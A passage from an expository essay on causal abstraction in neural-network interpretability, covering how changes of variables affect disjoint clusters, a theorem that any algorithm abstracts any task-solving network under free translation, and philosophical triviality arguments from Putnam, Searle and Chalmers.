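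The example circuit has four input bits, A₁ to A₄. In the original version, B₁ is 1 when A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 when A₃ and A₄ match, and the output C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ match. The version with changed variables also has two intermediate bits, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is the same as B₁. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

In the re-carved circuit D₁ affects nothing, whereas both B₁ and B₂ affect the output in the original. With D₁ in one of their clusters and D₂ in the other, the original therefore can't be a constructive abstraction of the re-carved circuit. Yet a translation that sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ match, turns the re-carved circuit's mechanisms into exactly those of the original.

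For example, setting B₁ to 0 in the original circuit corresponds to setting D₁ to 0 in the re-carved circuit and giving D₂ a new mechanism that returns 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. (The replacement the paper lists for this intervention actually sets B₁ to 1.) For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the original circuit outputs 0. Setting B₁ to 0 makes the two match, so the output becomes 1. The re-carved circuit also outputs 1 after its changes, because A₃ and A₄ differ and D₂ is therefore 1.

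Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept abstraction under translation as a minimal account of implementation, relative to any class C, because it guarantees that someone could in principle control the system through the high-level variables. They acknowledge the intuition that the re-carved circuit does not really implement the original algorithm. The intuition is natural, since the circuit reaches its answer in one step and the intervention works by installing a comparison of A₃ and A₄ that no single part of the circuit made before. In their view, the intuition concerns what makes a good explanation, which takes more than implementation.

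### How the requirement weakens

Constructive abstraction requires disjoint clusters of particular low-level variables, whereas abstraction under translation requires only that the clusters be disjoint after some translation in C. Enlarging C weakens this requirement because it can add abstractions but never remove one.

If C contains only reorderings of the variables, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction, because clusters don't depend on the order of their members. If C contains rotations, the tilted conjunction satisfies the definition. The change from (x₁, x₂) to (a, x₂) lies outside this class, because rotations preserve distances and this change increases the distance between states 00 and 01 from 1 to √2. Only a wider class includes it, and the widest contains every bijection. Sutter and colleagues use a similar series of widening classes for neural networks, starting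 with the identity map, then orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection), then invertible neural networks of adjustable size.

Three stored bits have eight states, and 35 yes-or-no properties divide those states evenly, counting a property and its negation as one. For each class, the table gives the number of three-bit factorisations that it can reach from the original bits and the number of these properties that can become a single low-level variable.

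| Class C | Factorisations reached, of 840 | Properties available as one variable, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Reorderings | 1 | 3 |
| Recodings by XOR | 28 | 7 |
| All bijections | 840 | 35 |

Suppose a high-level model has one variable for the majority value of the three bits and another for whether the first two bits differ. Their clusters overlap in the original bits because the majority depends on all three. An XOR recoding can give the second property its own variable, but the majority still depends on all three variables in every such recoding. If the recoding can be any bijection, each property can have its own variable, because the two properties together divide the eight states into four pairs and a third bit can distinguish the states in each pair.

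In a state space this small, no bijection gives disjoint clusters to the majority and the first bit. If the clusters were disjoint, the majority would be 1 in half of the states whose first bit is 1, just as it is in half of all states, but it is 1 in three quarters of them. Layers of real-valued neurons have far more possible states, and Sutter and colleagues prove that with arbitrary bijections, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it.

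### Staying within a layer and preserving the inputs

Researchers rarely consider bijections of a network's entire state. Sutter and colleagues build a translation from one bijection per layer, so that it follows the order in which the network computes.

The AND network shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let e be 1 when the stored bit x₁ differs from the output and 0 when they agree, and use e in place of x₁. This change of variables is a bijection, but e combines x₁ with the output, which the network computes later from x₁. When x₂ is 1, the output copies x₁. Setting e to 1 then leaves the model with no solution, because x₁ would have to differ from its own copy, while setting e to 0 leaves it with two, because x₁ and its copy agree whether x₁ is 0 or 1. The translation is still exact, because the old model has the same number of solutions once we rewrite its mechanisms to match. But we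 cannot carry out the intervention by running the network forward.

If each layer has its own bijection, every new variable depends only on the previous layer, as the old ones did. An experimenter can run the network up to a layer, translate its activations into the new variables, overwrite some of them, translate back and continue the run. When the new values come from runs on other inputs, Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. In the tilted example, with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), the intervention replaces r₁ with 0 and leaves r₂ at 1.

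The inputs must stay fixed for a different reason. If a translation could swap 0 and 1 in both inputs and in the output, a network that computes AND would become one that computes OR, since x₁ OR x₂ is the negation of (NOT x₁) AND (NOT x₂). An OR algorithm would then count as an abstraction of a network that gives the wrong answer whenever exactly one input is 1. Interchange interventions also require both models to receive the same base and source inputs, which makes no sense if the translation changes them. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the translation behind a distributed interchange intervention to leave the inputs unchanged. Sutter and colleagues also fix the output by always reading it as the network's most probable answer. Without this condition, a translation could still turn AND into its negation by flipping only the output.

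## Which changes of variables leave the clusters intact

If we translate a model and its interventions by any translation T, a constructive abstraction of the original model is still an exact transformation of the translated one, because every translation is exact. Each intervention I becomes T ∘ I ∘ T⁻¹, which undoes T, applies I and then reapplies T.

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable must also depend only on its own cluster of the new variables, and setting it must correspond to a hard intervention on that cluster. Zaghw and colleagues use the XOR recoding, which replaces x₁ with a = x₁ XOR x₂, to show how both conditions can fail when the high-level model has one variable for each original bit. Recovering x₁ now requires both a and x₂, so x₂ would have to belong to two clusters. Setting x₁ to 0 means copying x₂ into a, which is not a hard intervention because the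 value given to a depends on x₂.

Some translations do keep the clusters disjoint, and Zaghw and colleagues prove which ones.

### Recoding inside blocks

Their theorem assumes a deterministic low-level model whose variables are grouped into blocks. A block here is a cluster chosen in advance; Massidda and colleagues use the word for a wider grouping. Every variable belongs to a block, and every block corresponds to exactly one high-level variable. The theorem allows only hard interventions on whole blocks, any number at a time.

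Two kinds of change do no harm. An internal recoding, D, applies a bijection to each block separately, using nothing from the other blocks. A permutation, σ, moves each variable to the position of one with the same range of values. It can scatter a block among positions that other blocks used to occupy, in which case the block's new cluster is wherever its variables land. The theorem is that a translation T preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, with the new clusters where σ puts them, if and only if

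T = σ ∘ D

for some internal recoding D.

Suppose four bits are split into two blocks, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. Let D replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂ and leave the other bits alone, and let σ swap the second and third positions. D maps the state (1, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0, 1), which σ then maps to (0, 0, 1, 1). The first block now occupies positions 1 and 3, which contain 0 and 1. These two values are enough to recover x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 XOR 1 = 1. The same recoding that broke the clusters when x₁ and x₂ belonged to different high-level variables leaves them intact here because both bits belong to the same one.

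Larger blocks allow more changes of variables. Four bits have 16 states, which have about 21 trillion bijections. If each bit is its own block, only 384 of the bijections qualify, and these only flip or reorder bits. With two blocks of two bits, 3,456 qualify. With all four bits in a single block, every bijection qualifies, but there is only one high-level variable.

When every block is a single variable, the theorem corresponds to Garrabrant's factorisations. The two stored bits of the AND network have four joint states, so there are 24 bijections on them. Eight of these only flip or reorder the bits, which preserves the factorisation {x₁, x₂}. The other 16 give the two remaining factorisations into bits, eight for each. Disjointness is therefore relative to the variables in the sense that a translation preserves it for every abstraction if and only if the translation stays within one factorisation.

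### The proof in both directions

Suppose first that T is an internal recoding followed by a permutation. To find the value of a high-level variable, we read the variables at its block's new positions, return them to their old positions, undo the recoding and apply the old map. None of these steps uses another block. An intervention that set the block to constants now sets the new positions to the recoded constants, which give the same high-level value as before. The models still agree, as they do under every translation.

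For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues need only the abstraction that discards nothing. It has one high-level variable per block, whose values are the joint settings of the block's variables. This abstraction is constructive, so T preserves it by assumption. The full setting of each old block therefore depends only on that block's new cluster, so T⁻¹ splits into separate maps, one per block.

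Each of these maps reaches every setting of its block, by the definition of an alignment. If one of them sent two settings of a new cluster to the same old setting, we could fill in the rest of the state identically in both cases, and T⁻¹ would send two different states to the same one, which an invertible map cannot do. So each map is a bijection. Together they form the inverse of the internal recoding, so T has the required form.

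The theorem assumes that the new clusters are specified in advance, which leaves a small gap in the claim that no wider class would work. Suppose one block is a single variable with four values and another is a pair of bits. A translation can store each block's value in the other. Every abstraction survives with the two clusters exchanged, but no permutation between variables with matching ranges can exchange them, so the translation falls outside the class. There is no gap if all variables have the same finite range. There is also none for a layer of real-valued neurons if T and its inverse are continuous, because a block and its new cluster must then contain the same number of variables.

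### A translation that mixes blocks and spares one abstraction

A translation outside the class must break some abstraction, but it can leave a particular one standing. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four bits in the same two blocks as before. The high-level variables record whether the two bits in each block differ, so they are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. The translation is

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₃, y₂ = x₂ XOR x₃, y₃ = x₃, y₄ = x₄.

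This change of variables mixes the blocks, since y₁ and y₂ both contain x₃. But the two copies of x₃ cancel in y₁ XOR y₂, so it still equals x₁ XOR x₂, and each high-level variable still depends on its own pair.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns all the abstractions on the blocks together. The abstraction that keeps each block whole does break, because recovering x₁ requires both y₁ and y₃. Recording only whether two bits differ discards exactly the information that the translation spreads across the blocks.

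Zaghw and colleagues check only the state map in this example, and the interventions do not carry over as cleanly. Setting (x₁, x₂) to (1, 0) becomes setting (y₁, y₂) to (1, 0) if y₃ is 0, and to (0, 1) if y₃ is 1. The two bits differ either way, as they should, but an operation that depends on y₃ is not a hard intervention on y₁ and y₂. A hard intervention could replace it in a circuit where x₁ copies x₃ and x₂ copies x₄. In a circuit where x₃ copies x₁ and x₄ copies x₂, y₁ is 0 in every ordinary run. Holding it at 1 leaves the model with no solution, because x₃ would have to differ from the bit it copies. The clusters therefore stay disjoint in both circuits, but only the first circuit preserves the whole constructive abstraction.

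### Blocks that learning can recover

The same freedom is a problem for researchers who train a model to find the hidden factors behind its data. Suppose a function called a decoder produces each image from some hidden factors. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) explains that recoding the factors with a bijection and building the inverse into the decoder leaves the images exactly the same. Researchers therefore can't identify the original factors from the images alone. They have to restrict either the decoder or the distribution of the factors, and hope that only trivial recodings remain possible.

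The remaining changes of variables often include more than trivial recodings. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines a weaker goal, block-identifiability, which requires the learned block to be an invertible function of the true block, so that it contains all the information about that block and nothing else. It considers an image and an altered copy with the same content but different style. Under its assumptions, an invertible encoder trained to give both versions the same values in certain coordinates recovers the content as a block. But the definition covers only one block at a time, so the remaining coordinates could still mix content into style, and then the theorem on abstractions would not apply to the two blocks.

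Two other results recover all the blocks together. Independent subspace analysis starts from data that are a linear mixture of groups of signals. The groups are independent of one another, but signals within a group need not be. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, proves that the split into groups is unique, up to swapping groups of equal size and applying an invertible linear map inside each. The proof assumes finite covariances and sets aside any Gaussian part of the data, since rotating two independent Gaussian signals with equal variance gives two more independent signals. Theis also tested three standard algorithms, designed to find individual independent signals, on a mixture of a two-dimensional group and a single signal. None recovered the original mixing in any of 100 runs, but two of the three found the groups.

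Lachapelle and colleagues study non-linear decoders that are additive, meaning that the image is a sum of parts and each part depends on its own block of factors. They prove that if the true decoder is additive and a learned additive decoder reconstructs the data perfectly, the learned decoder recovers the true blocks, up to reordering and an invertible map within each block. The proof also requires other conditions, such as that the factor values seen in training form one connected region.

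The result also requires the true decoder to be sufficiently non-linear. A linear decoder is additive under any grouping of the factors, so additivity would not rule out a linear change of variables that mixes the blocks.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two moving balls, where each block is one ball's position. They scored how well a learned block predicts the matching ball's position, out of 100. When the two positions were statistically dependent, additive decoders scored 99.9 on average and non-additive ones 78.1, although both kinds reconstructed the images with very small errors. When the positions were independent, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a model has separated the blocks. Additive decoders also can't represent one ball passing in front of the other.

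Independent subspace analysis and additive decoders leave open only a reordering of whole blocks and an invertible recoding inside each. All such changes belong to the class in the theorem, so every constructive abstraction built on the blocks survives them, as long as the researcher keeps track of which block went where. (Interventions on groups of hidden variables can also stop short of individual variables: Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, show when they identify a causal model only up to an abstraction.)

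### Carrying an edit from one model to another

If two networks have learned the same blocks but encode them differently, an edit to a block in one should correspond to an edit in the other. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Each observation is a list of ten numbers that depends on four hidden factors, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂, which take independent random values between −1 and 1. Each pair (s, u) contributes a mixture of s, u, s², su and u², and the observation is the sum of the two contributions. The high-level model keeps only s₁ and s₂.

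The experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. The code had two blocks of two numbers, and each block had its own branch of the decoder. There was one reference model and ten others. A model was kept if its reconstruction error was at most 0.01, where always guessing the average observation gives an error of 1. The reference model and four of the ten others met this threshold, while the remaining six had errors of about 0.1.

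Each edit gives s₁ or s₂ a new value. Because u can vary, many settings of a block correspond to the same value of s, so the researchers chose the setting nearest to the current one in the reference model. They then converted the edited block to each other model's variables, using a linear map with a constant term fitted to the codes that the reference model and the other model gave for the same observations. They compared each model's output with the observation that the true formula gives when only the chosen factor changes. The table shows the errors over 5,000 edits of each factor.

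| Model | Reconstruction error | Error after editing s₁ | Error after editing s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Recipient, seed 2 | 0.0079 | 0.0119 | 0.0105 |
| Recipient, seed 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0093 | 0.0103 |
| Recipient, seed 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0106 | 0.0110 |
| Recipient, seed 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0095 | 0.0109 |

No error exceeds 0.012, and the models have most of that error already when they rebuild an unedited observation.

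Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. The decoders had the same additive form as the data, labelled examples revealed which block carried which factor, and the six failed models were excluded before any editing. The match is also only approximate, so it doesn't establish an exact abstraction in any of the models. Because s₁ and s₂ are independent, with no arrow between them in the high-level model, the experiment can't show whether a causal relation between two concepts would survive the translation. It also didn't test a translation that mixes blocks, where the theorem predicts problems.

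### Coordinates inside a block

A block-sparse featurizer breaks a network's activations into groups of directions, and each group is active or inactive as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one can rotate the coordinates inside a group, with matching rotations in the encoder and decoder, without changing the subspace or the reconstruction. The rotation also preserves the length of the group's vector. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which applies such featurizers to images, therefore uses this length to show where a concept is present. Instead of interpreting the coordinates that training happens to produce, it computes new axes from the group's contribution to the activations, ordered by how much that contribution varies along each. The new axes are convenient for a reader, but the causal model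 doesn't determine them.

Recoding a block also doesn't change which of its settings count as the same high-level value. Zaghw and colleagues show that if two abstractions group the settings in the same way, after accounting for the recoding, they can differ only in the names they give the high-level values. So a cluster has causal meaning as a whole block, or as a subspace if the recodings are linear, but its individual coordinates have none of their own. In the two-ball example, if a model has recovered the blocks, replacing a ball's whole block with its value from another image moves the ball to its position in that image. Replacing only the block's first coordinate might move the ball sideways in one such model and diagonally in another.

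## When every change of variables is allowed

A translation that mixes clusters can destroy a constructive abstraction, but it can also create one, as the 20-degree rotation did for the tilted conjunction. The number of abstractions we can create this way depends on which translations we permit. Sutter and colleagues permit any bijection within each layer and prove that, under five premises, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction under translation of every network that solves the task. An algorithm here is a high-level causal model without loops that has the same inputs and outputs as the network.

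The premises are:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states, where a hidden state is the full list of the layer's activations.
- For every layer and every output, some hidden state in that layer makes that output strictly the most probable.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its intermediate variables can have its own coordinate in some layer, with causes in earlier layers than their effects, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
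- The network gives the right answer for every input.

### The proof on a lamp with two switches

The staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up, has only four possible inputs, so we can write out the whole construction. Suppose a network has one hidden layer with two real-valued coordinates, h₁ and h₂, which copy the switch positions A and B. The lamp is on if h₁ and h₂ differ by more than ½. This network compares the switches without computing whether both are up.

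Another algorithm does work this out. Its intermediate variable Z is 1 when both switches are up, and the lamp is on when at least one switch is up and Z is 0. The algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Without a translation, this algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network. Neither h₁ nor h₂ alone determines Z, so Z's cluster would need both. An interchange intervention on Z would replace the whole hidden state, so the lamp would depend only on the source input. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the network's lamp would be off. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets Z to 0 and leaves both switches up, so the lamp would be on.

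The proof gives new coordinates to the hidden states that occur in ordinary runs, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the state. We can do this by numbering the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, in that order, and setting both new coordinates, u and w, equal to the input's number. Z's cluster is u, with Z equal to 1 if u is 4 and 0 if u is 1, 2 or 3, and w is left over. If an experimenter overwrites u, w still records both switch positions.

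An interchange intervention on Z takes u from the source run and w from the base run. If the two inputs differ, the result is a pair such as u = 4, w = 2, which no ordinary run produces. The inverse of the translation has to send this pair to some hidden state, but we haven't yet chosen which. We can therefore pick any unused hidden state that makes the lamp do what it should according to the algorithm. The table shows one set of choices for (h₁, h₂).

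| Base input | Source (0, 0), u = 1 | Source (1, 0), u = 2 | Source (0, 1), u = 3 | Source (1, 1), u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), w = 1 | (0, 0) off | (2, 2) off | (3, 3) off | (4, 4) off |
| (1, 0), w = 2 | (2, 0) on | (1, 0) on | (3, 0) on | (5, 5) off |
| (0, 1), w = 3 | (4, 0) on | (5, 0) on | (0, 1) on | (6, 6) off |
| (1, 1), w = 4 | (6, 0) on | (7, 0) on | (8, 0) on | (1, 1) off |

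The network determines the four cells on the diagonal, which are ordinary runs, and we chose the other twelve. For example, with base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), the experimenter runs the network on both inputs, translates the hidden states, and combines u = 4 with w = 2. Translating back gives the hidden state (5, 5), and the lamp goes off because the two values are equal. The algorithm also turns the lamp off, because Z is now 1. The network and the algorithm agree in all sixteen cells.

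The table pairs only sixteen points with sixteen hidden states, but a translation must pair all of them. Sutter and colleagues give a procedure that traces each unpaired point back through the existing pairs until it reaches a free one. With infinitely many inputs this trace might never end, but a simpler argument covers that case. Removing countably many paired points from each copy of a layer's state space leaves equally many points in both, so some bijection pairs the rest.

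For algorithms with several layers of variables, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer. It treats every hidden state that earlier interventions can produce as if it came from an ordinary run, gives it new coordinates, and then chooses hidden states for the new mixtures. At each layer, the leftover coordinates must still determine the values of all earlier high-level variables, so that the algorithm's next variables can be computed from them.

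There are always enough hidden states to choose from. The network's functions are continuous, so if one state makes an output strictly the most probable, all states close enough to it do too. Each output therefore has uncountably many such states, while a countable set of inputs produces only countably many mixtures.

The same network also implements other algorithms. Suppose Z instead records whether at least one switch is up, and the lamp is on when Z is 1 and the switches are not both up. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the lamp should now be off, whereas it was on under the previous algorithm. To match this, we only have to replace (6, 0) in the bottom left cell with a state such as (9, 9), and adjust the other cells in the same way.

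### Which premises real networks meet

The construction needs spare hidden states, which countable inputs guarantee. Suppose the lamp network's hidden layer could hold only the four states that ordinary runs produce, and consider the algorithm in which Z records whether both switches are up. An intervention that takes Z from source (1, 1) and everything else from base (0, 0) must end in the state for (1, 1), the only state where Z is 1. The states for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must therefore have the same leftover coordinates. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the intervention then ends in the state for (0, 0), where the lamp is off. Under the algorithm the lamp should be on, so no translation works.

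The set of possible texts is countable because every text is a finite string of tokens, and there are only finitely many images of a given resolution. Inputs that range over a continuum are not covered, including those in the equality task that Sutter and colleagues use in some of their experiments, where each input is a list of sixteen real numbers.

Computers also store activations with finite precision, so a real layer has only finitely many states. There must then be enough unused hidden states that lead to the right output to cover the mixtures that need one. Usually there are more than enough. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than 16 bits, while a vector of 1,000 coordinates with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits per token. But a single 16-bit coordinate cannot identify a long text, so recording the whole input in every coordinate depends on infinite precision.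 A finite version would need larger clusters, or clusters that hold only the value of their own variable.

Whether different inputs always have different hidden states depends on the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that they do, with probability 1, in transformers with random initial weights. The proof fixes every weight but one. Two given inputs then have the same hidden state only if the remaining weight has one particular value, which has probability zero. Since there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that some pair shares a hidden state is also zero. The proof again ignores rounding. *Parasite Features* (2026) relies on the same property and cites a separate 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues in support.

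Other networks can map different inputs to the same activations. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, the first two neurons are both 0 whenever the first pair matches, whatever the matching value. No translation of that layer can recover the first input, so an algorithm that stores a copy of it there is not an abstraction of the network. The theorem therefore fails for algorithms that use information the network has already discarded.

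Sutter and colleagues found no such collisions in a small network trained on the equality task, among 1,280,000 random inputs, in any of ten repetitions. But when they compared these hidden states with a random 10,000 of them, the smallest distance in the third layer was about 0.0003, while the smallest distance between states with different outputs was about 0.09. Training had moved the hidden states of inputs that needed the same answer very close together without making them identical.

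The proof also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the stated premise. When high-level variables sit in several layers, later layers must keep different hidden states distinct, whether inputs or interventions produce them. One can usually choose states that stay distinct, but not if the next layer maps a whole region of them to a single point.

A network that solves the task already has a hidden state for every answer that some input requires, so the premise about outputs adds only that there are no ties and that the network can also produce any output the algorithm gives only under intervention. The premise can fail in language models. If the final vector has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, some tokens may never be the most probable, whatever the vector is. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

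The premise about order restricts which algorithms can be mapped onto a network. A chain of five intermediate variables, each computed from the one before, needs five hidden layers, so it cannot be mapped onto a network with three, however wide its layers are. Large models have enough layers for most algorithms that researchers propose, but not for a procedure with hundreds of sequential steps.

A network that gets some inputs wrong can't satisfy the exact definition, because the two models must also agree when nobody intervenes, but it can come close. In the lamp table, the network determines only four of the sixteen cells. Even if it gave the wrong answer for every input, we could fill the other twelve correctly, and 75% of the interchange interventions would succeed. With 1,000 inputs, 99.9% would succeed. This helps explain why Sutter and colleagues could fit almost perfect translations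 to untrained language models.

### Interventions that use only values from runs

The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including those that take their values from runs that already include one. There are only countably many interchange interventions. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction also covers values that no run produces, such as u = 2.7 in the lamp example, which the proof doesn't give a meaning.

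This restriction offers limited protection. We could let every number count as a value of u, with Z equal to 1 when u is at least 3.5 and 0 otherwise. The hidden states with the lamp on are as numerous as the points in the plane, and so are those with the lamp off, so we can still match every combination of u and w to a suitable state. Geiger, Harding and Icard also allow the maps in a constructive abstraction to be partial, so that some low-level values have no high-level counterpart. Their definition therefore permits leaving 2.7 without a meaning.

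Combining values from ordinary runs can also produce an unrealistic state. For example, u = 4 and w = 2 each occur in such runs, but together they put the network in the state (5, 5), which no switch position produces.

### Why disjoint clusters exclude so little

When the premises hold, the theorem's result depends only on a network's output for each input, the order in which it computes its layers, and the number of states and coordinates in each layer. If two networks solve the same task, have the same number of layers with the same widths, and keep all inputs distinct, the theorem assigns them exactly the same algorithms. This is true even if one network compares the switches directly and the other counts them.

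Disjointness was meant to give each high-level variable its own location, and formally it still does. In the lamp example, only Z uses u. But u and w each contain a complete record of both switches. Disjointness restricts which coordinates a variable may use but not what information they contain, and an unrestricted translation can put all the information into every coordinate. Each high-level variable can then have its own cluster without needing a coordinate that another variable uses.

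With eight states, no bijection could do this for the majority of three bits and the first bit, because every combination of the new variables' values had to be one of those states. If the same eight states are points in a plane of real numbers, a translation can move them onto a diagonal line, where either coordinate identifies the state. The combinations off the diagonal correspond to hidden states that never occur in a run, so this works however strongly the majority and the first bit are related.

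### Rocks, walls and separate parts

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄, in order. If we let "A" mean "r₁ or r₃" and "B" mean "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

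*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) examines the view that the mind is a program and the brain is its hardware. Searle argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor. If walls run word processors, we learn nothing about the brain from being told that it runs a program. If running the right program were also enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds too.

Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock did. A computation also determines what would have happened with a different input or starting state. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a natural reply is that an implementation must also get these conditionals right. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails, but also that this requirement does not rule out trivial implementations of automata without inputs.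 Any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set implements every such automaton. The dial and clock together record where the system started and how long it has run, and a suitable labelling can map this record to any sequence of states.

Chalmers solves this by giving the computation's states parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, and the next value of each entry depends on the current values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each entry corresponds to a separate part of the system and the parts affect one another as the entries do. A dial and a clock don't have enough parts for a complicated program. This condition on implementation has the same form as the disjoint-cluster requirement, with entries as high-level variables and physical parts as clusters.

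This answer fails under free translation, which can supply as many parts as we need. Neither of the lamp network's two parts, h₁ and h₂, can serve as Z, but translation replaces them with u and w, and u can. Like the dial, u records the whole input and leaves the rest of the computation to the labels. The variables u and w are separate, but each depends on both h₁ and h₂, so they don't correspond to separate places in the network.

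One could require the parts to be separate places in the network. This blocks the construction, because the algorithm with Z fails on the untranslated lamp network, but it also excludes implementations that most researchers would accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that they did not find the equality algorithm in a trained network when they used clusters of individual neurons, but did find it after rotating each layer. Anyone who defines implementation in a way that allows the rotation has to explain why the definition excludes the lookup table.

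Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. Its mapping achieves more, because the network and the algorithm match on other inputs and under interventions on separate variables. But its scope is narrower, because it applies only to systems that solve the task. A rock does not solve the equality task, so the theorem does not imply that a rock implements an algorithm for it. The theorem shows that a network's behaviour determines which algorithms it implements, apart from limits on size and order, but not that everything implements everything.

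Even this is awkward for anyone who thinks that a mind depends on which computation a brain performs. Shagrir raises the worry that under Chalmers's theory one system may implement several automata at once, and so have several minds. If any translation is allowed, the worry extends to every algorithm that fits.

### The reply from generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation, which requires only control through the high-level variables. The lamp table fully meets this definition because it specifies how to set Z, and the lamp always responds as the algorithm requires. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any algorithm, though the recipe may be impossible to follow in practice.

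Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem with results showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment. People usually welcome those results, even though the results also leave open how the model is encoded. Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention restricting the mappings, either by accepting only natural ones or by starting from an independent theory of what internal states represent. Either restriction would have to be based on something other than control and intervention.

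Instead, they rely on their distinction between implementation and good explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and they want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are of shapes and faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down as well. We can predict this only if the arrows lead to the same internal states of "same" and "different" that the faces did. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect that success.

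Suppose the first switch in the lamp network can also stop at 0.9. With the second switch down, the hidden state is (0.9, 0), which is not in the table. The proof pairs this state with an arbitrary u and w, so we learn nothing about Z. With the original coordinates, and h₁ as the cluster for "the first switch is up", we could have counted 0.9 as up and correctly predicted that the lamp is on.

There is some evidence that such predictions work. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations to locate causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency, where other prediction methods could fail.

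Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting, because it uses complete knowledge of the network and its hidden states. They found that a translation fitted to an untrained language model failed on sentences with new names, while one fitted to the trained model worked. Testing on new inputs can therefore detect some translations that act as lookup tables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the required translations are very hard to learn, even with large invertible networks. This is true of one algorithm, which copies the first input of the equality task. Its fitted translation reached over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples but never more than 55% on the full training set of 1,280,000. For the other algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on this task, flexible translations worked almost perfectly, including on test inputs, so difficulty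 of learning does not reliably distinguish a real implementation from a contrived one.

The theorem still applies however many new inputs we test, because we can add them to the original set and get a translation that is perfect on all of them. Generalisation therefore has to be a condition on how someone found the translation, rather than on whether one exists. A method given some of the inputs must arrive at a translation that also works on the rest. The result then depends on the method, especially on which translations it can represent and which it prefers. We still have to choose a class of translations, but we can now test that choice.

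Success on new inputs is not sufficient either. A translation could itself compute whether both switches are up, using a rule that also holds for new positions. It would then generalise well, but the rule would be part of the translation rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues suspect that something like this happens even with linear translations, which sometimes gave higher accuracy under intervention than the network had on the task.

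I think the reply correctly explains why the lookup table is a bad explanation, but accepting it means giving up disjointness as a test.

 The lookup table and the original coordinates both have disjoint clusters, and only their performance on new inputs separates them.

### Keeping the network in states it normally reaches

Another reply is to object to the hidden states that the proof assigns to mixtures, such as (5, 5). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common intervention methods push networks into states outside their natural distribution. It also constructs examples in which such a state activates a pathway that ordinary runs don't use, while the output still matches the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls this pernicious divergence and contrasts it with harmless divergence, which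 occurs in directions that don't affect later layers. The lamp table relies on pernicious divergence in all twelve of the cells we chose.

If we accepted only interventions that end in states from ordinary runs, the proof would fail, as it did when the hidden layer had just four states. But this rule would also forbid many of the most useful experiments, such as holding P at 1 in the original staircase circuit while only one switch is up. A workable rule has to allow some unnatural states and exclude others. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so we can't check such a rule against known answers.

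Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting translations to linear ones when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a translation's accuracy against its complexity. They compare this to an older debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A sufficiently complex probe can learn the property itself, and researchers proposed several ways to penalise complexity without settling on one. Restricting translations to linear maps rules out the lookup table, but *Parasite Features* reports that even rotations can pick up a neuron that plays no causal role in the network.

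## Allowing only rotations and other restricted maps

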